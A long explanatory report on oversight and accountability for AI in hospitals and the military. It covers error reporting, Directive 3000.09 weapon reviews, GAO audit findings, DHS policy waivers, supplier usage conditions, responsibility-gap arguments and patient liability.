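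The researchers describe AEGIS as a proof of concept with illustrative thresholds. They haven't tested it in a working hospital or measured how much staff time it needs. For now, it is useful mainly because its rules are explicit enough for others to find the flaws in them.

### Errors that nobody reports

Monitoring depends on knowing the right answer for each patient. This is fairly easy with the brain-bleed software, because a radiologist reads every scan. It is harder with autonomous retinal screening, where nobody checks the patients the software clears. A clinic could send a random sample of those patients' retinal photographs to a specialist.

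Staff reports can reveal problems that routine measurements miss, but existing systems collect few such reports. Afdideh and colleagues cite a study by Babic and colleagues that found 943 reports about 823 AI devices in the FDA's database of adverse events from 2010 to 2023, or little more than one per device. The database records events such as injuries and malfunctions. A gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as one, so companies don't have to report it.

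In August 2026 ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, extended its confidential Problem Reporting Network to cover errors and near misses involving AI. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) also described ECRI's survey of 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety and compliance. In the past year, 31 per cent had come across an AI output they thought was wrong or misleading, and 9 per cent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35 per cent were unsure either whether errors had happened or whether errors had affected patients; the article is inconsistent about which.

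These figures are shares of leaders, not error rates, and people who manage safety may hear about only a fraction of what happens on the wards. The large share of leaders who didn't know is probably the more informative result.

AI errors probably go unreported for several reasons. A wrong output often looks plausible, and a doctor who spots an invented sentence in a draft note may delete it without reporting it. Staff may also fear that a report will show that they missed the error. After an injury, an investigator may record a wrong dose without asking whether software suggested it. AHRQ therefore advises hospitals to add AI categories to their incident forms, define what counts as an AI safety event and train risk managers to recognise one.

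More reports would help hospitals find faults they share. If three hospitals each notice one odd result after the same update, none may think it worth investigating, but ECRI could see the pattern if all three reported it. But reports alone wouldn't be enough to calculate an error rate.

### Switching off and retiring a system

When a serious fault appears, someone has to be able to stop the software quickly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends that oversight staff have the power to suspend a system during an investigation. If only a committee that meets once a month can use this power, a defect may harm patients for weeks. The hospital needs a named person on duty, with a deputy, who can switch the system off and explain the decision later.

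The person who can switch off the software will hesitate if the hospital can't manage without it. The brain-bleed software is easy to switch off because radiologists can go back to reading scans in order of arrival and urgency. But a breast-screening service that had used AI to cut its readings by 44 per cent, as in the MASAI trial, would immediately need 79 per cent more readings. It might have to postpone appointments or keep using software it no longer trusts. A hospital should plan how it would manage without the software before it reduces staff, and occasionally practise doing so.

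Eventually the hospital will retire the software for good, perhaps because it has found a better product, decided that this one never helped, or learned that the supplier has gone out of business. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends planning for safe removal from the start, including in case technical support ends. Staff need to know the exact date the flags will stop, or they may assume that the software checked an unflagged scan and found nothing. The hospital should also keep the logs and a record of which version ran when, because a missed bleed may not be discovered until long after the software is gone.

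## Checks on military and security AI

An outside regulator examines much of the AI hospitals buy, but armed forces mostly have no such regulator. The US Department of War writes its own rules for autonomous weapons, runs its own tests and can waive its own requirements. Congress and its auditors usually see the results later. The checks therefore depend heavily on officials willing to delay a system their department wants.

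### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The updated version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it, so a Patriot battery in automatic mode qualifies.

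A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group. A drone sent to destroy a particular column of tanks would be semi-autonomous. If its crew instead sent it to destroy any tank of a certain model that it found in a valley, it would be autonomous, because a model of tank does not count as a specific group.

Both kinds of weapon must let the people who command and operate them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each attack. Officers can exercise judgement in advance by choosing when and where to use a weapon. The weapon must then complete its attack within the time and area they intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask an operator.

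This flexibility makes sense for missile defence, but nearly every weapon design leaves some judgement to a person, so the phrase alone gives reviewers little reason to reject one.

The directive also allows for some error. Developers must reduce "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive sets no numerical limit. The strike on the school in Minab does not clearly fit this definition, because commanders apparently meant to hit the building but were wrong about what it was.

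### Which weapons need senior approval

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that someone will monitor it in use. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the setting requires a new review.

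Many weapons are exempt. Applied to some familiar kinds of system, the rules would probably work out as follows.

| System | Status under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on one tank chosen by an operator | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Patriot battery in automatic mode, defending a base against missiles | Autonomous, with operator supervision | No |
| Gun that fires at people while an operator watches | Autonomous, with operator supervision | Yes |
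| Drone that attacks any enemy radar it finds, without supervision | Autonomous | Yes |
| Software that attacks computer networks | Not covered | No |

The exemption for missile defence depends on a weapon's intended target rather than on who might get hurt. It covers supervised weapons that engage equipment, such as incoming missiles, but the Patriot batteries that shot down two crewed aircraft in 2003 were also deployed to stop missiles. Exempt weapons skip only the most senior review and must still pass tests and a legal review. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review for other weapons too.

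Software that recommends targets to planners, as Maven does, also seems to be exempt from senior review. The directive doesn't cover systems that are not weapon systems, and Maven may not be one. If Maven is part of a weapon system, it is probably semi-autonomous, because people select from the targets it finds and ranks.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would have brought the Iran targeting process under review before the war. It would also make review much harder, because a kill chain includes databases, staff procedures and many separate programs, any of which may change from week to week. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

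The rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered an updated directive within 90 days and annual reviews of it. The deadline was 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide.

A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty update. He asked how the department would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. An annual review could help keep the rules in line with the technology, but it also gives the department a chance each year to remove any rule that slows it down.

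The number of weapons that need review will probably grow. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in December that officials were pressing ahead with the command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

### Testing and legal review

Developmental testing checks whether a weapon meets its specification. In operational testing, troops use it under realistic conditions. Directive 3000.09 requires both kinds of testing for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the tests must include opponents who adapt.

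Any change to the software after initial operational testing requires further tests to show that the safety features still work. Developers of AI weapons must also show that they can reprogram the software quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A separate office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves the operational test plans for the largest programmes.

These are sensible requirements, but the directive doesn't specify how many trials are enough. A test range can perhaps stage a few hundred engagements, far too few to measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

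Lawyers separately review new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, China and Russia, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan have not. The United States still reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding.

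Article 36 leaves each state to judge its own weapons and does not require it to publish the results. Lawyers who review AI weapons also depend on testers. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, so a lawyer reviewing a drone that selects its own targets needs to know how often it mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one. Tests done only in a desert are weak support for a legal opinion about using the drone in a town, and a later software update could undermine the opinion altogether.

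On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo that shortened some of these reviews for counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. One military service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation, and commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

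Ten days may be enough to review a jammer that closely resembles an earlier one, and troops without protection from drones are in danger. The time limit is more worrying for a weapon with new target-recognition software, because lawyers may need to question the test results and wait for more. Having to justify every refusal in writing also gives officials a reason to approve doubtful requests.

Britain's rules apply to more kinds of AI. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 policy on dependable AI, covers military AI in general, including office software and decision support as well as weapons. A policy like this would apply to a target database or planning tool that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Project teams must assess a system's ethical risks, and more serious risks need approval at a higher level. Each main part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for this work,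 and those officers reported their progress in the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Like the American directive, though, JSP 936 relies on the department that issued it to check its own compliance.

### How practice compares with policy

The best public evidence about American practice comes from a review published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The review covered the department's six tenets for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo, which include oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. In an NPR story republished by KJZZ, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that the tenets are not formal rules but that people building military AI understood them to be important.

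GAO surveyed officials on 10 projects out of more than 300. The projects included systems that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions.

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects whose teams had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
| Projects whose requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 of 10 |
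| Authorised posts filled in the Responsible AI Division, February 2026 | 3 of 10 |

The first of these findings is the least worrying, because a team that has found no risks in a targeting system may not have looked for any. The lack of alignment is more serious, although Czyz said some of the projects were at an early stage and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The uncertainty about monitoring matters most, because Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. If any of those three projects is such a weapon, the official responsible for it did not know about a binding requirement.

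The survey can't show how common these problems are across the department. Even if GAO had picked the projects at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent of all projects. The officials were also describing their own work, so the results probably look better than those of an inspection would.

The Responsible AI Division, which helps the rest of the department apply the tenets, had seven vacancies, and officials told GAO that it was unlikely to fill them while its parent office reorganised. The council through which different parts of the department share advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times reported that during that gap, officials from four parts of the department ran into problems that more collaboration could have eased.

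By April 2026 the department had also not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI plan. This affects weapons directly, because officials conducting senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 must check that any AI in a weapon is consistent with that plan.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and enough staff for the division. The department agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* adds that GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out two older recommendations. One was to define which organisations are responsible for which parts of its AI work. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, had complained of confusion over these responsibilities at a hearing in May 2025.

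Hegseth answers such criticism by saying that committees take months or years and that the slower side loses. Some of GAO's findings suggest that oversight would slow the department less than he implies. Six of the ten parts of the department it surveyed said shared tools and advice would help them apply the tenets, and a council that meets regularly would take very little time.

Outsiders know even less about the senior reviews of autonomous weapons. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming. The public therefore cannot tell how many weapons the reviewers have approved or rejected,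 or how many were exempt from review.

A secret review can still be careful, and publishing test results would help an enemy defeat a weapon. But the department could release the yearly number of reviews, rejections and waivers without describing any weapons.

### Domestic security agencies

The main government-wide policy on AI is M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on matters such as civil rights or safety, but it does not cover national security systems. Most federal agencies must also publish an inventory of how they use AI, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) notes that the military does not have to. GAO's auditors had to choose examples from a classified list of more than 200 activities.

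NSPM-11 requires officials to write a separate policy for national security systems by early September, as consistent as possible with the civilian one. It also requires rigorous testing and gives agencies 120 days to propose standard test methods. It rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's policy on the subject, and the guidance attached to it. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismissed NSPM-11's assurances about civil liberties as lip service. That judgement could prove too harsh if agencies publish and follow the test methods.

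The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs US border control, airport screening and immigration enforcement, has its own AI policy, Directive 139-08. The directive covers the department's intelligence units and national security systems as well as its ordinary work. It prohibits officials from relying solely on AI output to make an arrest, carry out a search, impose a civil penalty or deny a government benefit. It also bars improper large-scale monitoring and the prediction of people's future behaviour.

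A revised version took effect in September 2026. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the prohibitions. The officer must consult relevant colleagues and record the reasons, and the waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy.

FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* reports criticism of the policy's waivers, which let an officer set aside a rule. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He pointed out that waivers never expire, that nobody independent reviews them, and that the officer need not tell Congress or the public. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center expected any competent officer to find a justification for a waiver.

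Some power to make exceptions is reasonable. No policy can cover every emergency, and an officer who must write down the reasons for a waiver at least leaves a record that an inspector can examine later. Bowman's objections are strong because the department could easily address each of them without giving up the power. It could publish the number of waivers, set an expiry date for them and have its privacy office review them. The requirement to follow government-wide policy is also a weak check on national security systems, since M-25-21 does not apply to them.

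The revision also narrows when human oversight is required. The previous version required it for any AI that affected safety or rights, and for AI used in significant or final decisions. The new one requires it only for high-impact uses. If software flags a traveller and an officer then searches her bags, the department might argue that the officer's own suspicion was the principal basis for the search, in which case the directive would not require oversight of the software.

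Immigration and Customs Enforcement may provide an early test of Directive 139-08. In September it awarded a $125 million contract for services that would make it possible to monitor a million people and identify possible crime or fraud before it happens. The agency told FedScoop that it would assess any AI the contractor uses against the directive. Whether that AI meets the ban on improper monitoring, or obtains a waiver, will show more about the policy than its wording does.

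The European Union's AI Act draws a similar line by exempting systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act still covers police forces and border agencies, so a facial recognition system at an airport will count as high-risk once the delayed rules take effect. If an army lends a surveillance system to the police, the Act applies to that use. The difficult cases will arise when a government describes ordinary police work as national security.

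### Conditions set by suppliers

Companies that sell AI to the military can limit how their customers use it. In early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Pentagon entered a legal dispute over whether companies should be able to set such limits.

The Pentagon wanted contract terms that permitted "any lawful use". Anthropic refused and insisted on restrictions against autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger military systems. A federal court blocked the designation with an injunction, according to an analysis by Fudan University. An appeals court has since upheld the designation, according to a headline carried alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) in early October. Anthropic could still seek further review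 at that point.

NSPM-11 made the government's position policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable, or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* concluded that a company could no longer withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns.

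The government has a good argument about control. Commanders can't plan an operation around software that a company might switch off halfway through, and voters can't remove a company's managers the way they can remove a president. The rule on changes also helps safety, because a supplier that quietly updates a model can invalidate tests the military has already done.

Anthropic also has a strong argument in the dispute. A developer may know better than its customer how a model fails, and restrictions agreed before a contract begins do not surprise a commander during a battle. An "any lawful use" term rules out only what the law prohibits, and American law has no general ban on autonomous weapons. If the government has too few staff to carry out its own checks, a supplier's conditions may be one of the few outside checks.

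Suppliers' terms of use are still a weak check. A supplier usually can't see what happens on a classified network, so it may never learn that a customer has broken the terms. The Pentagon also has several other approved suppliers and can give the work to whichever company asks for the fewest restrictions. A limit that Congress wrote into law would apply to all of them, and the legislators who set it would answer to voters.

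### Nuclear weapons and the UN talks

Some nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision itself. Russia has made no comparable public promise.

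The 2022 commitment is more useful because it also covers the information leaders receive. If Petrov had reported the false alarm of 1983 as genuine, a Soviet leader could have made an entirely human decision to retaliate against an attack that wasn't happening. But these are political statements, and inspectors can't check whether a state is keeping its word.

The American position has also become less clear. Guidance under the Biden administration's memorandum prohibited agencies from removing humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 rescinded that guidance, and its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though it called for a classified annex. Congress declared in December 2024 that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear order, and a presidential memorandum can't repeal that declaration.

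For other weapons, the main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already bans blinding lasers. A group of government experts has worked on a text that would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and restrict the rest. The group's mandate required it to report to a review conference in November 2026. States in this forum decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

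The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, backed further talks on autonomous weapons in December 2024. In that vote, 166 states were in favor, and Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. A year later, the United States also voted against a similar resolution. Supporters could negotiate a treaty without these countries, as other governments did in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel mines. A treaty would bind only the states that joined, and those with the most advanced autonomous weapons have the least reason to join.

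## Why responsibility is hard to assign

After an AI system harms someone, "Who is responsible?" can mean four things: who caused the harm, who deserves blame, who must explain what happened, and who must pay. A hypothetical hospital case shows how much the answers can differ.

A hospital uses software that recommends doses of a blood thinner. The supplier retrains the model, and the new version recommends doses that are too high for patients with a rare liver disorder. The supplier has told customers to test each version on their own records before using it. The hospital's pharmacy manager skips the test to meet a deadline, although it would have revealed the fault. A junior doctor approves a dose that looks normal, and the patient bleeds badly.

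| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the harm? | The supplier and the doctor, among others | Without the new version or the doctor's approval, the patient would not have received the dose |
| Who deserves blame? | The pharmacy manager | She knew about the test and chose not to run it |
| Who must explain? | The consultant in charge of the patient | The patient is in her care, though she never saw the dose |
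| Who must pay? | The hospital's insurer | It agreed to cover injuries to patients |

Now suppose the supplier had tested the model carefully, and the manager did run the test but found nothing because the hospital had never treated anyone with this disorder. Three of the answers stay the same, but it is hard to name anyone who deserves blame, which is called a responsibility gap.

### The argument for a gap

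Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, began with the way people usually divide responsibility for a machine. The manual tells operators what the machine will do, so those who follow it accept responsibility for the result. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible for the defect. Matthias thought this division fails for machines that learn, because neither side can predict what they will do. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons. Their shared reasoning runs roughly as follows:

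1. People deserve blame for a harmful act only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody has enough control or foresight over the acts of a system that has learned its own rules.
3. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
4. So when such a system causes harm, there may be nobody to blame.

Sparrow argued that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considered this the least that attackers owe their enemies, and concluded that using truly autonomous weapons would be unethical.

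Blame plausibly depends on foresight, but a person may not need to foresee the specific harm. A driver who speeds through a village can't know which child will step into the road, yet he deserves blame for hitting one because he knew the danger and could have slowed down. By that standard, a hospital that knows its software recommends a harmful dose once in 10,000 cases has some foresight. Matthias dismissed such statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee that the machine will avoid errors. That seems too strict, since doctors rely on the same kind of knowledge when they prescribe drugs and can deserve blame for choosing badly.

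The claim that nobody has enough control to be held responsible is strongest for systems that keep learning in use, because they have to make mistakes to learn what works. Most medical AI is locked, meaning it stops learning, before it reaches patients. Developers still can't read a locked neural network's rules directly and have to infer them from its behaviour, which limits how well they can predict what it will do. But people choose its training data, its alert threshold and the patients it is used on.

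Matthias's own medical example shows how much a programmer's choices matter. He described software that looks for lung cancer cells in places with no senior pathologist. Its developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this meant more false alarms. Matthias argued that the programmer is therefore not to blame for a false alarm. He was probably right, but that is because the programmer made a sensible trade-off. A programmer who had made the trade-off carelessly would deserve blame for the same false alarm.

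Sparrow argues that machines can't deserve blame because blame makes sense only for something we could punish, and punishment requires the ability to suffer. Destroying a robot would not satisfy a grieving relative who wanted justice. The argument seems safe to accept for a dosing program or a missile battery.

Sparrow's argument applies to fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. His example is a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. He accepted that the autonomous weapons of his day were more like long-range artillery, whose users take responsibility for stray shells. But he thought a version of the responsibility problem arises with decision support, when a fighter pilot has to trust an AI system's label of "friend" or "foe" without time to check it.

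### Replies to the argument

One reply is that whoever chose to use the system remains responsible for the risk they accepted. Sparrow objected that the more freely a weapon chooses its targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choice. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act for themselves but can't bear full responsibility for what they do. The comparison may weaken his objection, because most people would blame a commander who armed children, whatever the children then did. The original reply is convincing when the decision to use a system was reckless, but less so when the risk was reasonable, as in the second version of the dosing case.

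In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens proposed "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees to accept responsibility for whatever the machine does. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, provided the person was free to refuse. It also gives the victims' families someone to question. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone blameworthy, just as paying for a window their child broke doesn't make parents guilty of breaking it.

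Others see an ordinary problem of "many hands", in which several people each contribute a little to a bad outcome and nobody's share seems large enough to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility is harder to work out afterwards when a system is more complex. The Minab strike fits this description because the reported failures were spread across analysts, database staff and commanders. A good inquiry could assign each group a share of responsibility, so the apparent gap may exist only because the investigation is unfinished. An inquiry would not close the gap, however, if everyone did their job properly.

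Clinicians who share responsibility with developers and hospitals may also examine AI advice less critically, a concern raised in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*.

Another reply is that victims can be compensated even if nobody deserves blame. Matthias mostly treated moral responsibility and legal liability together, and concluded that manufacturers could not justly bear either. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some kinds of liability require only a fairly simple causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention. Matthias himself noted that if a technician loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm through no fault of his own, society shares the cost through taxes and insurance.

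Some gaps in responsibility may be real but tolerable. Doctors already accept that a patient can die from an allergic reaction nobody could have predicted. Dosing software might halve the number of serious bleeds, yet some of the remaining bleeds would be nobody's fault. Refusing to use the software for that reason would leave patients worse off.

An error for which nobody is to blame is easier to accept in a hospital than in a war, because patients stand to benefit from the software and can often refuse it, while civilians near a target do not benefit and cannot refuse. Sparrow accepted that some accidental deaths in war are nobody's responsibility, but objected to weapons that would typically cause such deaths. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, note that accountability has long deterred harmful actions. Organisations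 would have a reason to choose systems nobody understands if doing so let them escape blame. Someone should therefore always have to justify the decision to use a system, even if nobody deserves blame for a particular error.

### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" began as a slogan in the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to turn it into requirements that engineers could design for. They argue that having a human in the loop is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on may have neither the information nor the options to influence the outcome. Drawing on a philosophical theory of free will, they set two conditions:

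- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human involved in the system's design or operation.

The algorithm failed the tracking condition because it ranked patients by predicted spending, while the people using it cared about illness. Human approval didn't make the process at Minab meet that condition either, because the process apparently didn't take into account that the building was a school. An implanted defibrillator can meet both conditions without anyone approving each shock, because it responds to dangerous heart rhythms and a cardiologist who understands the device chooses the setting.

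These conditions are a better test than asking whether a human was involved, but they are harder to check because nobody can test a learned model in every situation where it might be used. Even when the conditions are met, there may be no one who deserves blame, since the cardiologist may choose a sensible setting and the patient may still be harmed. Good design can make responsibility gaps rarer, but it probably can't remove them all.

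### The moral crumple zone

Matthias and Sparrow worried that nobody would deserve the blame, while Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, was more concerned that the wrong person would get it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology.

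One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming it mainly on human error. The operators had shut off pumps needed to cool the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and the reading they used instead was misleading. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish accepted that the operators made mistakes, but objected that concentrating on them hid the part played by designers, managers and regulators.

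Doctors could end up in a similar position. In interviews for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, physicians said that responsibility ultimately stays with them, although they don't control how the AI works. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey, 77.4 per cent of respondents held clinicians responsible for an incorrect AI-assisted diagnosis, 49.5 per cent held developers responsible, and 28.3 per cent held institutions responsible. Respondents often named more than one. A survey can't establish whether blaming the clinician is fair, though it may be if they had time to examine the patient properly.

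The hospital's procedures can also affect how much blame a doctor receives. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes an experiment in which mock jurors considered a lawsuit against a radiologist who had read a CT scan with AI. They were almost 50 per cent more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, than if the radiologist had read it both before and after. But a radiologist may not be able to choose, because the hospital has to provide the time for a second reading.

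A fairer way to judge a reviewer is to ask how many competent people would have caught the error in the same conditions. If reviewers typically catch 40 per cent of a system's errors, 60 per cent of them would have missed this one too. In that case, whoever set the reviewer's workload and relied on the review deserves at least as much scrutiny as the reviewer.

### Blaming the hospital

People also tend to blame hospitals more when AI is involved. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes two experiments by Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues (2026) in which people reacted to hypothetical cases of patients injured by medical care. In the first, participants held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to consider legal action, when the injury was attributed to AI, alone or with a doctor, than when it was attributed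 only to a doctor.

The second study compared three ways of working. In one, AI did the main task with limited oversight. In another, it produced a result for a doctor to review or build on. In the third, the doctor made an independent assessment and combined it with the AI's input. Participants held the hospital significantly less responsible in the third case and said they were less likely to complain.

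Intentions to sue in an imagined case may not predict real lawsuits. The results also show only what people blame hospitals for, which may differ from what hospitals deserve blame for. Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, whose researchers took part, says the work highlights the importance of "visible and meaningful" physician oversight, but hospitals could make oversight visible without making it meaningful. Merely describing their AI as collaborative might reduce complaints without preventing any errors, and could shift blame to the doctor.

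### Records

Nobody can reliably answer any of the four questions without reconstructing what happened. In the dosing case, an investigator would need at least five kinds of record to do that.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Version of the software and its settings | Whether the dose came from the retrained model |
| Inputs, as they were at the time | Whether the software had information about the liver disorder |
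| Output, as the doctor saw it | Whether the screen showed a warning |
| Approvals and overrides, with times and reasons | Whether the doctor had a realistic chance to check the dose |
| Name of the person who accepted the risk, and the evidence they had | Whether the manager ran the test |

Without the last record, the investigator couldn't tell a manager who skipped the test from one who ran it and found nothing. The hospital also has to save the output itself, because rerunning a language model may not reproduce it. And the records have to be connected, unlike the analyst's note about Minab, which never reached the target database.

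A hospital in Shenzhen has decided in advance who is liable for which errors, according to *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine*. Developers are liable for harm from proven design flaws, insufficient training data or known errors they failed to correct. Clinicians are liable if they override a correct recommendation or skip the required checks. If both the AI and the clinician were wrong, the hospital, the developer and independent experts review the case together.

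Assigning responsibility in advance is clearer than waiting until after an injury, but it may encourage doctors to defer to the software, because a doctor who overrides correct advice is liable, while one who completes the checks and follows wrong advice faces only a shared review. The hospital keeps the logs, and its AI centre is one of the software's developers, so an independent body should probably hold a copy.

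Cockburn (2026), in *Accountability Is A Design Property*, recommends mapping who can change what across suppliers, operators and the companies that connect their systems. Cockburn, who works in industry, also suggests that regulators could presume against the operator or supplier when evidence is missing. Without a rule like this, an organisation may be better off after an accident if it kept poor records. But the rule could be harsh on a small clinic whose supplier doesn't provide usable logs, so the presumption should fall on whoever was able to keep the record.

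## Liability and redress for patients

Suppose a woman arrives at an emergency department with a weak left arm and slurred speech, because a clot is blocking an artery in her brain. The hospital's triage software analyses her scan but doesn't flag it, so the scan waits an hour in the reading list. The radiologist misses the clot too and reports the scan as normal. A colleague finds the clot the next morning, too late for the treatments that might have reopened the artery, and the patient never regains the use of her arm.

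The patient could sue the radiologist, the hospital or the company that made the software. Each claim requires different evidence. In the United States, the details vary by state, but the general pattern is similar.

### The claim against the radiologist

To win a malpractice claim, a patient whose radiologist missed a clot must show that the radiologist's work fell below the standard of a reasonably competent radiologist and that this caused her injury. The missed clot alone does not prove substandard work, because competent radiologists miss some clots. Both sides would hire experts to argue about how visible this one was.

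Courts have had few chances to decide how a competent doctor uses AI. The software's failure to flag a stroke could even help the radiologist's defence. If most radiologists are less careful with unflagged scans, as the British breast-screening readers seem to have been, an expert witness could describe the error as normal. The patient's lawyers would reply that a competent radiologist knows the software misses some strokes. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a 2025 brief in *JAMA Health Forum* that called doctors' position "no-win", since they are expected to rely on opaque tools while taking full responsibility for the outcome.

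Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. Suppose a patient is left disabled after her stroke goes unnoticed overnight, and that 45 per cent of patients with strokes like hers recover well if treated promptly, compared with 30 per cent otherwise. Of every 100 such patients whose strokes go unnoticed overnight, 70 do badly, and 15 of those 70 would have recovered well with prompt treatment. The chance that the delay caused her disability is therefore about 21 per cent. American courts normally require her to show that the delay more likely than not caused it, so she would lose even if the radiologist had been plainly careless. Some states allow compensation for the lost chance of recovery, which would give her part of the full amount.

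### The claim against the hospital

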